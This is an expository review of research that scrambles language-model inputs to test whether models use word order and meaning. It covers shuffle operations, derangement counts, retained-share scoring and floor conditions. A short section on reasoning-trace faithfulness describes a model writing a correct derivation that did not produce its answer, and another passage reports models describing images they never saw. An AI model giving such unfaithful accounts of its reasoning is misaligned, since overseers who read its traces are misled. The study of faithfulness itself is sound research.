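# Scrambled and shuffled inputs as tests of whether language models use meaning

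## What a scrambled input is meant to show

Researchers use scrambled-input tests to find out what a language model relies on when it processes a text. They disrupt a text that the model handles well, then run the model again to see how much its performance drops. The disruption can range from putting the words in random order to altering one number in a worked solution. Here, *scramble* means any such disruption, and the *intact condition* is the same test on the original text.

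In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa, a language model with extra training in sorting reviews into positive and negative. They gave it a line from a film review, "the film's performances are thrilling", and a random reordering of it, "'s thrilling film are performances the". The model labelled both positive with full confidence. People infer that if the score hardly changes when the word order is scrambled, the model was not using the word order. More generally, they infer that the model was not using any information that a scramble can remove without lowering the score.

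The film review is no cause for concern, because the word "thrilling" is enough to reveal its sentiment. But Pham and colleagues also tested models that judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, a task that seems to depend on the meaning of whole sentences. They shuffled one question in each pair, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into strings like "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" More than 83% of the models' correct verdicts stayed the same. In their view, a system that truly understood language would reject such input, or guess if it had no way to reject it.

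In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) give a philosophical reason for expecting that. On the truth-conditional view of meaning, understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. A thoroughly shuffled string states nothing that could be true or false, so nothing can follow from it. Yet the models they tested mostly went on labelling shuffled sentence pairs as if something did. This standard is stricter than it looks, because a person who saw only the shuffled film review would also guess that the reviewer had a good time.

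### How a language model takes in text

A language model works on *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and a separate program, the tokenizer, translates between text and tokens (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To write, it samples one, adds it to the text and repeats.

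Many of the models in the early shuffling experiments were trained to predict masked words rather than the next word. *BERT* (2018) introduced this training, which masks randomly chosen tokens in a text and has the model predict them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with "the early bird catches the worm". A next-word model must predict "catches" from "the early bird" alone, whereas a masked-word model with only that word hidden can also use "the worm". RoBERTa is a masked-word model and today's chatbots are next-word models, so a result about one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

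The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, must be given word order separately. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers, then lets the vectors influence one another through an operation called attention, which does not itself account for their order. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, therefore adds a second vector to each token's own, computed from the token's position. For position *p*, the even-numbered entries of this second vector are sin(*p* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*)) and the odd-numbered entries are the matching cosines, where *d* is the length of the vector and *i* numbers the pairs of entries. Other designs learn the position vectors during training. Without position vectors, according to *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), the model would process its input as a *bag of words*, meaning the words and their counts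 without their order.

So the information about order is available, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses it on a particular task.

The experiments mostly report scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Pham and colleagues used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and most of the tasks they picked have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks on which guessing scores much lower: AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A score of 55% on scrambled input is therefore only slightly above chance on a two-answer task but far above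 chance on AIME.

### Reasoning traces and faithfulness

Many current models write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the common format, in which the trace sits between tags that mark it as thinking and the answer follows the closing tag. The model generates tokens the same way on both sides of that tag, and it predicts its answer from the question and the trace together.

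That makes a trace something a researcher can scramble. Chen and colleagues write the ordinary case as P(*a* | *q*, *r*), the probability of answer *a* given question *q* and trace *r*. They then replace *r* with an altered version of itself and see whether the model still arrives at the right answer. (Putting the lines of a trace in random order made very little difference on their mathematics problems.)

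The main interest here is *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the model's answer. It is easy to confuse with correctness. Suppose a model recognises a problem from its training data, recalls that the answer is 42, and then writes a flawless derivation ending in 42. The derivation is correct but unfaithful, because it didn't produce the answer. If an arithmetic slip in a trace leads the model to a wrong answer, the trace is faithful, at least in that respect. People who read traces to find out why a model did something need them to be faithful, but can't establish that by reading alone. Altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes provides some evidence from outside the text.

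### Why meaning and word choice are hard to separate

Write-ups of scrambling experiments tend to contrast semantic content with surface statistics. *Semantic content* is what a text says, including who did what to whom and which step follows from which. *Surface statistics* are facts about which words occur, how often, and near which others, regardless of what the text says. "The dog bit the cat" and "The cat bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events. If the meaning of every sentence depended on word order in this way, shuffling would remove the semantic content, keep the word counts, and cleanly test whether a model uses meaning.

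In most sentences, word order repeats information that other cues already give. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, give the example "The cat is chasing two balls". If it is shuffled to "Is chasing two balls the cat", a reader still knows what happened, because "is" needs a singular subject and balls do not chase things. They propose that this redundancy explains why shuffling seems to have little effect on models. A model may lose no information when such a sentence is shuffled, because the other cues remain.

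In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often grammatical cues are redundant by testing whether people could tell who did what without them. They reduced clauses from real text to the verb, subject and object, and removed any endings that revealed the grammar. They then showed 484 English and Russian speakers the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, and asked which noun did the action. Participants were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network on a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. Readers can tell from "dog", "chewed" and "bone" that the dog did the chewing, but they need grammar to tell who helped whom from "helped", "Ray" and "Lu".

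These figures cover only sentences reduced to three words. Long sentences with several clauses would be harder to reconstruct, while surrounding context, which the participants did not have, would make the task easier. The figures still affect how to interpret a score that drops only a few points when the input is shuffled. Such a score could come from a model that works out who did what to whom in nearly every sentence, or from one that fails on the sentences where order matters, since those are too few to lower the average much.

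A further difficulty is that surface statistics are themselves a source of meaning. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces this idea to the linguist J. R. Firth, who drew on Wittgenstein's view that a word gets its meaning from its use. Latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that long predates current models, applied the idea by giving each word a vector based on the passages it appears in. Two words that never appear together can end up with similar vectors because they affect the meanings of passages in similar ways, and the method picks up synonyms and opposites without using grammar. A model that uses only surface statistics therefore ignores how the words of a particular text combine, but it may still encode a good deal of knowledge about what the words mean.

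The information that shuffling removes also depends on the language. English relies on word order to mark subject and object. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) points out that word order in Finnish and Turkish mainly signals what the sentence is about or what it emphasises.

### Where the scramble goes

Researchers use scrambled inputs in three different ways. The most familiar is to train a model on ordinary text and then scramble its input at test time, which helps show what the trained model uses. The film review was an example, as is any experiment that disrupts a finished reasoning trace.

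Scrambling the training data tests what a model needs in order to learn. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order, then briefly fine-tuned them on intact examples of each task. The models did surprisingly well. The researchers attribute this to information about which words tend to occur in the same sentence, which shuffling within sentences preserves. The result does not show that the finished models ignore word order, since they could have learned to use it from the intact examples.

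More recently, *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) tested models trained on two altered versions of speech addressed to children. One version shuffled the words, producing lines such as "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". The other kept the syntax but removed the information about which words accompany a given verb. A learner that gets verb meanings from sentence structure should do poorly with the shuffled version and well with the other, while one that gets them from neighbouring words should show the opposite pattern. With only the shuffled version, a drop in performance could simply mean that the training text was worse overall.

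Scrambled text can also serve as a control, to check whether a measurement shows what it seems to show. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) examines how similarly different models organise sentences internally. Wu and Khosla computed the distance between every pair of sentences in each model's internal states, then correlated these distances between models. A high correlation might mean that the models handle meaning in similar ways, or only that they all received the same words. So they also ran the comparison on paraphrases, shuffled sentences and bare word lists. The correlation fell when they removed sentence structure, which suggests that shared vocabulary did not fully explain it.

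Scrambling can also be informative when it changes little, because that result can count against the more interesting interpretation. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) studies units in small multilingual models that respond to particular languages. Shuffling the words left both the set of units and their activity almost unchanged, so these units mainly track a language's tokens and have little to do with its syntax.

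A falling score is harder to interpret in any of these settings, because scrambling removes both word order and well-formedness, as *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) acknowledges. In that study, full scrambling brought two models' accuracy at predicting words close to zero in every language tested. The models may have depended heavily on word order, or models trained on sentences may simply do badly on strings that are not sentences, whatever information they normally use.

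### Scrambled sentences in psychology

Psychologists were scrambling sentences long before language models existed. In the 1880s, James McKeen Cattell reported the *sentence superiority effect*, which is that people recognise and remember words better when the words form a proper sentence. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* (Mascelloni, Zamparelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "out prince swamp the of the white of are carriage horses pulling dangerous the". Few readers can repeat this string, but repeating the words is easy once they form a sentence about white horses pulling the prince's carriage out of the swamp.

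In one experiment, 24 German speakers read seven-word strings one word at a time, rehearsed them silently, and then judged whether a given pair of words had appeared in sequence. They were right 93% of the time after correct sentences and 76% after words in random order. Accuracy was 92% for grammatical but absurd sentences, such as one in which a woman "navigates" a shoe, and 89% for sentences with a grammatical gender error.

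In rapid reading, people identify words in absurd sentences nearly as well as in sensible ones. Massol, Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *The contribution of semantics to the sentence superiority effect*, flashed four French words for 300 milliseconds and then indicated which one to report. Sensible sentences gave 180 readers an advantage of 11.8 percentage points over scrambled versions of the same words, and nonsense like "your bag drinks big" gave 9.9, so most of the benefit comes from syntax. The effect extends to single letters. Massol and Grainger (2025), in *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, found that readers identify a letter such as the V more accurately in HE RUNS OVER THERE than in THERE HE OVER RUNS.

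Why sentences help memory is less settled. In *Syntax, morphosyntax, and serial recall*, Schweppe, Schütte and colleagues (2021) describe two accounts. Either people store familiar runs of words as chunks, or remembering words uses the same processes as understanding and producing speech. An earlier English experiment supports the second account, since people recalled pairs like "insulting roof" better than "roof insulting", and nobody has a stored chunk for either. When Schweppe and colleagues repeated the experiment in German, the natural order helped only if the adjectives also had the right endings.

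Brain imaging suggests that people also tolerate some scrambling, which somewhat weakens the contrast that results like these encourage between people, who need word order, and models, which do not. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, scanned 47 people as they read twelve-word sentences in which neighbouring words had been swapped up to seven times. The brain's language areas responded as strongly as they did to intact sentences. The response dropped to the level for a list of unconnected words only when the scramble moved related words far apart. People seem to keep combining words into phrases as long as related words are close together, so some tolerance of shuffling in a model does not prove that it reads in an inhuman way.

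### The questions the evidence bears on

Scrambled inputs are used to ask three questions about a language model. The narrowest is whether it uses word order, and the answer can differ from one task to the next. The second is whether its answer depends on the logic of the reasoning steps, or would be the same if the steps were reordered or contained mistakes. The third is whether the reasoning trace affects the answer at all, or the model would have given the same answer without it. The last two questions have different answers more often than one might expect, because a model can rely entirely on its trace by copying an answer that appears there, without using the logic.

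We can't tell from a score whether a model understands language without first deciding what understanding requires. Pham and colleagues hold that a system with understanding would refuse a shuffled sentence. Sinha, Jia and colleagues, whose models succeeded after training on shuffled text, suggest that the tasks may have been too easy to test for understanding, or that human understanding may depend less on sentence structure than people have assumed and more on knowing how the world usually works.

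## Choosing the scramble: what each operation removes and what it leaves

An ideal test of whether a model uses word order would change only the order of the words, but no operation quite does that. Each one preserves some properties of a text and destroys others, so the choice of scramble limits what the result can show.

The operations are easiest to compare on a single sentence. "Maria sold her brother a bicycle" has six different words, and their order matters because "Her brother sold Maria a bicycle" describes a different sale. Two of the operations need surrounding text, so suppose the next sentence is "He paid forty dollars."

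### From whole sentences to single letters

The mildest operation puts whole sentences, or the lines of a reasoning trace, in a new order. Each sentence keeps its own meaning, but the sequence of events or steps is lost, along with anything that depended on an earlier sentence. If the two sentences about the bicycle change places, "He" comes before the brother it refers to.

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* words, and an n-gram shuffle reorders these runs while keeping each one intact. Varying *n* shows how long a run the model needs. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) placed written reasoning in a model's prompt, cut it into consecutive blocks of *n* words, and shuffled the blocks. Accuracy on 1,500 multiple-choice questions was 69.6% when they shuffled single words, 78.3% with three-word blocks, and 83.5% when they shuffled only the order of the sentences.

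Shuffling single words within a sentence destroys its grammar but preserves which words occur together in that sentence. Shuffling words across the whole text also mixes words from different sentences, so "forty" can end up next to a "Maria" from another sentence.

Shuffling tokens also breaks up words. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". The tokenizer splits the last word into "books", "he" and "lf", so the shuffled version contains a stray "he" that looks like a pronoun.

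Scrambling the letters inside words, usually with the first and last letters fixed, keeps the word order. Some words become indistinguishable if a reader ignores the order of the inner letters, such as "form" and "from", an example given in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025). For a language model, the larger change may be that the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into more, smaller tokens.

Frequency resampling discards the text and draws new words at random, with common words coming up more often. Sinha, Jia and colleagues used it to build a training corpus the same size as the original, in which a word doesn't help predict its neighbours. They treated names as single units, so some multi-word names survived. Chen and colleagues drew words according to their frequency in the reasoning trace, which should preserve much of its vocabulary. But a word that occurs only once in a long text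 still has about a 37% chance of disappearing when the new words are drawn from that text.

Swapping in text from another item keeps the sentences fluent but changes what they say. Researchers can match the new text to the original in topic and length. Wang and Wei replaced the reasoning in their prompts with Wikipedia passages matched in both, and the passages gave almost no benefit.

Replacing content words keeps a sentence's grammatical structure but changes its meaning. Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested their models on sentences from Gulordava and others, who had replaced the content words with random words of the same part of speech and inflection. Some researchers go further and use nonsense words.

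The table applies each operation to the bicycle sentence. The token row assumes that the tokenizer splits "bicycle" into "bi" and "cycle".

| Operation | Possible result | Word counts | Original neighbouring pairs (of 5) | Length | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle sentences | He paid forty dollars. Maria sold her brother a bicycle. | Same | 5 | Same | Kept |
| Shuffle two-word blocks | a bicycle her brother Maria sold | Same | 3 | Same | Kept |
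| Shuffle words within the sentence | brother a Maria bicycle sold her | Same | 2 | Same | Kept |
| Shuffle words across the text | forty her Maria dollars a paid bicycle brother He sold | Same for the text as a whole | 0 | Same | Kept |
| Shuffle tokens | cycle her Maria bi a brother sold | Same for tokens only | 0 | Same in tokens | Mostly kept |
| Shuffle letters inside words | Mraia slod her bhtroer a bclyice | Changed | 0 as spelled | Same in words, usually more tokens | Kept for a human reader |
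| Resample by frequency in a large corpus | the was of town and it | Similar to the corpus on average | 0 | Same in words | Lost |
| Swap in another text | The museum opens late on Thursdays | Changed | 0 | Same if matched | Kept if matched |
| Replace content words | Laura sent her dentist a kettle | Same for "her" and "a" | 0 | Same in words | Lost |

### Measuring severity

The operations do not form a single scale from mild to severe. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, compared several of them in one experiment. They trained models to predict Wikipedia text with 512 extra tokens of earlier context, and scrambled that context in a different way for each model. If *L* is a model's average prediction error, the share of useful information that a scramble removes is

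(*L* with scrambled context − *L* with intact context) / (*L* without the context − *L* with intact context).

Each model had trained on the kind of scramble it met in the test, so unfamiliar input could not explain the losses.

For words at least 256 tokens after the scrambled part, shuffling the sentences removed 14% of the useful information, shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55%, and shuffling all the words together removed 84%. Replacing the context with earlier text from the same article removed 69%, less than the full shuffle. For words closer to the scrambled part, the replacement removed more than the full shuffle (55% compared with 41%).

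Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured disruption by how far the characters move, as a share of the text's length, and by a score from 0 to 1 for how many neighbouring character pairs survive. Turning "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" moves characters by an average of 29% of the length, but the pair score stays at 0.92. Flipping adjacent letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig" moves characters by only 4%, but the pair score drops to 0.32.

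They tested about 50 variations on the GLUE tasks. Models' scores correlated strongly with the pair measure and only weakly with the distance measure. The pattern also held for models that take single characters as input, so it isn't just an effect of letter scrambles breaking up tokens.

### Counting the possible orders

Six different words have 6! = 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders. On average, a random shuffle leaves one word in its original place, however long the sentence is. Some researchers therefore reshuffle until every word has moved. Orders that meet this condition are called *derangements*, and six words have 265 of them. The number of derangements of *n* items is *n*!/*e* rounded to the nearest whole number, where *e* is about 2.718.

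Both Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues and Sinha, Jia and colleagues required every word to move, and gave the number of possible orders as (*w* − 1)! for a sentence of *w* words. For six words that formula gives 120, but the correct number is 265. The formula counts only the orders in which the moves form one loop through all six positions, so it omits, for example, the order produced by swapping the words in three separate pairs. The published algorithm of Sinha, Jia and colleagues reshuffles until no word is in its original place, so it can produce all 265.

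The mistake probably did no harm. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues wanted 100 different shuffles of each sentence and dropped sentences too short to supply them. A five-word sentence has 44 derangements (the formula gives 24), and a six-word sentence has 265 (the formula gives 120). By either count, a sentence needs at least six words. Repeated words reduce the numbers further. For example, "the dog bit the cat" has only 60 distinguishable orders.

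Neighbouring words can stay together even when every word moves. In "brother a Maria bicycle sold her", all six words have moved, but "brother a" and "sold her" are still intact. In a random order of *n* different words, each pair of neighbours has a 1 in *n* chance of staying together in their original order, and 411 of the 720 possible orders of six words keep at least one such pair.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues measured how much of the original word order survived shuffling in a million sentences. They used BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 for shared runs of up to four words. Fully shuffled sentences averaged 0.04, while sentences shuffled in four-word runs averaged 0.55. To shuffle in runs, they picked runs at random positions until no more fit, then shuffled them along with the leftover words. A six-word sentence has room for one four-word run and two leftover words, and only two orders move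 all three units.

### Random shuffles and fixed rules

A random shuffle draws a new word order for every sentence, while a deterministic shuffle applies a fixed rule, such as one order for all six-word sentences and another for all seven-word sentences. Anyone who knows the rule can restore the original, so in principle a deterministic shuffle loses no information.

A random shuffle cannot be reversed in the same way. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The sun revolves around the earth". If this is a randomly shuffled sentence, a reader cannot tell from the words whether the original had the earth going around the sun.

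Some fixed rules do not depend on sentence length. One takes every other word, starting with the first, and then the rest, giving "Maria her a sold brother bicycle". Kallini and colleagues call this an even-odd shuffle because they number the first token zero. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) numbers from one and uses the same name for the version that begins with the second word, so the name alone does not show which order a researcher used.

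Whether a shuffle is random or fixed matters most when the score measures prediction. Randomly ordering six different words adds at most log₂ 720, or about 9.5, bits of unpredictability to the sentence, which training cannot remove. With a fixed shuffle, the model only has to learn the rule once. Kallini and colleagues trained small models on both kinds of text, and the random shuffle was the hardest to learn.

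Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), scrambling text by a fixed rule raised perplexity by 21.8% over intact text, and shuffling it randomly raised it by 33.6%. In the largest model they tested (14 billion), the figures were 17.0% and 39.3%. The larger model's perplexity on randomly shuffled text was slightly lower (3.44, against 3.62), but the percentage increase was greater because its perplexity on intact text had fallen more.

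Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, used fixed rules to ask why some languages withstand reordering better than others. They drew one order for each sentence length up to 80 words and applied it to every sentence of that length. The probability of drawing an order was proportional to *e*^(−*θd*), where *d* is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original. "Sold Maria her brother bicycle a", for example, has *d* = 2. The strength of the scramble depends on *θ*. When *θ* is large and positive, the text stays close to its original order. At zero every order is equally likely, and large negative values reverse the sentence.

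Small models trained from scratch on European Parliament speeches in ten languages had the highest prediction error when *θ* was near zero, but reversing a sentence made little difference. The models apparently had more trouble when related words were far apart than when their order was reversed.

Languages with relatively free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, did no better as a group than languages such as English and French. Vocabulary features, including how much of the text the most common words account for, predicted a language's error better than whether its word order was free or fixed. Together these features explained 97% of the variation when the researchers predicted each language from the other nine. That figure overstates their predictive value, because the error curves of all ten languages have a similar shape, and even an uninformative predictor reached 85%. When the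 strength of the scramble was held fixed, the vocabulary features explained 79% of the variation on average, compared with 65% for the free-or-fixed label.

Even with a fixed rule, a next-word model may be unable to use all the information in the text, because the rule depends on the sentence's length, which is unavailable to the model until the sentence ends. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the models' sensitivity to word order.

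Researchers can also create a fixed rule by accident. Sinha, Jia and colleagues started their random-number generator from the same seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could receive the same order. They checked by training another model with varied seeds, and most scores barely changed. The score on a test of grammatical acceptability rose from 31 to 50, though one would expect it to fall if the first model had benefited from learning the rule.

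### Removing too much or too little

A scramble damages fluency and grammar, and it can also introduce false cues. In "brother a Maria bicycle sold her", the word "her" looks like the object of "sold", but in the original sentence it modified "brother".

Token shuffles do extra damage that differs between languages. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that shuffling tokens raised prediction error more than shuffling words did, especially in languages such as Finnish, whose words split into more tokens. On the reasoning traces of Chen and colleagues the gap was enormous. One model still answered 78% of the AIME problems correctly after a word shuffle, but only 1% after a token shuffle. (Shuffling words before the tokenizer splits them also keeps the pieces of each word together, which leaks some order information into training text.)

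Other scrambles leave more information than researchers intend. Capital letters and punctuation can show where a sentence began or ended. One shuffled example from Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues still has a capital on "Boats", the first word of the original, whereas Mayer Martins and colleagues converted their text to lower case and removed the punctuation. A random shuffle also returns a three-word sentence unchanged one time in six. Readers can also reconstruct fixed phrases, such as "New York" when "York" and "New" appear in the same sentence.

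Some grammatical relations also survive by chance. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic parser on scrambled sentences and compared the relations it found with those in the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.18 after a full shuffle, 0.36 after shuffling within three-token windows, and 0.48 after reversing everything from a random point onwards.

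Scrambles differ in how much they change the input, so the amount of change is worth measuring. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, a full shuffle moved 91% of the words in English sentences, but a shuffle of content words alone moved only 16%. A smaller drop in accuracy after the content-word shuffle could simply reflect that fewer words moved.

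### Matching the operation to the question

Two operations are often more informative than one, because the difference between their scores points to whatever only one of them removes.

| Question | Operation | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order of sentences or reasoning steps matter? | Shuffle whole sentences or lines | Pronouns and words like "therefore" may lose what they refer to |
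| Does the model use word order within a sentence? | Shuffle the words of each sentence and make every word move | Choose sentences whose meaning changes with the order |
| How long a run of words does it need? | Shuffle n-grams, increasing *n* step by step | Long runs leave short sentences almost intact |
| Does it matter which words share a sentence? | Compare shuffling within sentences with shuffling across the text | The second also moves words further |
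| Can a model learn an unnatural word order? | Apply a fixed rule to whole words | A rule based on sentence length depends on something a next-word model cannot see in advance |
| Are word frequencies enough? | Resample words by frequency | Words drawn from the same text can preserve its topic |
| Does this particular text help, or would any fluent text on the topic do? | Swap in a text matched for topic and length | A close match may contain some of the same information |
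| Is the grammatical frame enough? | Replace the content words | The new words may form an implausible sentence |
| Does the model depend on normal spelling? | Shuffle the letters inside words | The number of tokens changes too |

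## Setting the comparison conditions and scoring the result

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly after a scramble may have lost almost nothing, or it may have lost most of what the text was giving it. Researchers need two other scores to tell which. One is the score in the intact condition. The other comes from a *floor condition*, where they remove the text in question altogether or replace it with something uninformative. The *retained share* places the scrambled score between them:

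retained share = (scrambled score − floor score) / (intact score − floor score)

The share is 100% if scrambling does no harm and 0% if the scrambled text helps no more than no text.

Suppose a model scores 90 on intact text and 80 on scrambled text. If the task has three possible answers, a researcher might use the guessing rate of 33 as the floor. The retained share is then (80 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 82%, and the scramble appears to have done little damage. But suppose the model scores 75 with the text removed. With 75 as the floor, the retained share is (80 − 75)/(90 − 75), or 33%, so the scramble removed two-thirds of what the text added to the score.

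A high floor also makes the result less precise. If the scrambled score were 82 instead of 80, the retained share would rise by about 4 points with a floor of 33, but by 13 points with a floor of 75.

The retained share becomes meaningless when the full-input score is barely above the baseline. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a deliberately hard benchmark for *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). On the second of its three test sets, a RoBERTa model that saw both sentences scored 43.3%, and another that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. With a gap of 0.7 points, one extra point on a scrambled test would raise the retained share by more than 140 percentage points.

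### Choosing a floor

The floor condition should omit what the scramble disrupts and keep everything else. For a scrambled reasoning trace, that usually means giving the model the question without the trace.

*MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions that come with images, tested 13 model configurations with parts of the input removed. They averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% without the question text and 29.7% with only the answer options. A researcher who scrambles the question text should use 43.8% as the floor, because the model still has the image and options. Using 29.7% would attribute gains from the image to the scrambled text.

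The simplest baselines are the guessing rate and the score from always choosing the most common answer, neither of which requires a model. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) adds a control that pairs each question with the options of a different question. A model that uses the question should then fall to chance, even though every sentence in the input is still well formed.

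Ideally, the floor and intact scores come from the same model. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on questions about chest X-rays, higher than three of the six systems it was a control for. Using that score as the floor for any of those three would make the ratio's denominator negative.

Even with the same model, the floor depends on how researchers ask the question. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks without telling the models. The models often described images they had never received, and on average they kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. When the researchers told one model, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A lower floor raises the retained share, so asking a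 model to guess can make a scramble look less damaging than it is.

The 70–80% figure is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it, with no correction for guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 52.5%.

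On the same benchmark, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images added only 1.2 points across five other models, compared with about 22 for GPT-5.1. (Images added 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.) Part of the difference from GPT-5.1 may come from the setup, since this study cut most answers off after 128 tokens, while Asadi and colleagues let their models reason at length.

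Some researchers discard the questions that models can answer without the removed material, so they don't need to subtract a floor. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably kept many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The researchers warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

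### Usable information

The share of information removed, as O'Connor and Andreas calculate it from prediction error, is one minus the retained share. What they measure is *usable information*, which an earlier paper by Xu and colleagues defined relative to a class of models *V*. For a context *X* and a next word *Y*, it is

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = min E[−log *p*(*Y*)] − min E[−log *p*(*Y* | *X*)],

where E is an average over the text and each minimum is over the models *p* in *V*. In practice, a researcher trains one model without the context and another with it, then subtracts the second model's average error from the first's.

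The definition ignores information that no model in the class can extract. Suppose a document contains a hash of a user's password, which is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse, and later continues "The user's password is". In principle the hash narrows the password to a few candidates, but a language model can't recover them, so the usable information is zero.

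O'Connor and Andreas also deleted words from the 512 tokens of earlier context. Keeping only nouns removed 20% of the usable information for the next 256 tokens, keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%, and keeping only names and quantities removed 39%. For words after those 256 tokens, a context of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave better predictions than the intact text, so the share of usable information retained can exceed 100%. Since deleting words cannot add information, O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the shorter context made the model less prone to overfitting, which means learning accidental details of its training text.

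"What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?" reports in its abstract that several destructive changes, including shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns, remove less than 15% of the usable information. Its detailed results are more mixed. Shuffling words within groups of three removed 14% for nearby words and 41% for distant ones. Shuffling within whole sentences removed 55% for distant words.

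These are also shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so even a scramble that destroyed all the usable information in the extra text would barely affect the model's predictions.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Earlier studies of context shuffling trained a model on ordinary text and scrambled only the test text. Khandelwal and colleagues did this in 2018 with LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers, and Sankar and colleagues did it in 2019 with dialogue systems. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020), Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues repeated the test on transformers. They shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage and measured how much worse the model predicted the rest. Shuffling barely increased the error on tokens more than about 50 positions past the shuffled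 part, so they concluded that the model may not use word order beyond that distance.

That result may be consistent with the finding by O'Connor and Andreas that shuffling all the words removed 84% of the usable information at distances of 256 tokens or more. Subramanian and colleagues reported the increase in error itself, without comparing it with a floor. If distant context contributes little to begin with, a scramble can destroy most of its value and still increase error only slightly.

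The studies also differ in whether they train models on scrambled text. O'Connor and Andreas objected that scrambling only at test time mixes two effects. A model may do worse because the scramble removed something useful, or because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the test inputs and the training inputs. Training a model on each kind of scramble, as they did, largely removes the second effect.

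They also ran the test-only version for comparison. They trained that model with the earlier context sometimes replaced by blank padding, so that the floor condition would be familiar too. Deleting words did substantial harm in this version, even in cases where it had removed no usable information from models trained on the shortened text. Shuffling within groups of three words did relatively little harm to nearby predictions in either version.

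Training on the scramble shows what a model can learn to extract from scrambled text, which may differ from what an ordinary model uses when it reads intact text. It also takes a lot of computation. The study needed roughly 100 training runs with a small model, and only the company that makes a commercial chatbot can retrain it this way. For such models, replacing the text with a well-formed passage from another item at least avoids malformed input.

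### Partial-input baselines

Removing text at test time also causes distribution shift, because a model trained on pairs of sentences was never trained on a hypothesis alone. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate model, called a *partial-input baseline*, on only part of the input.

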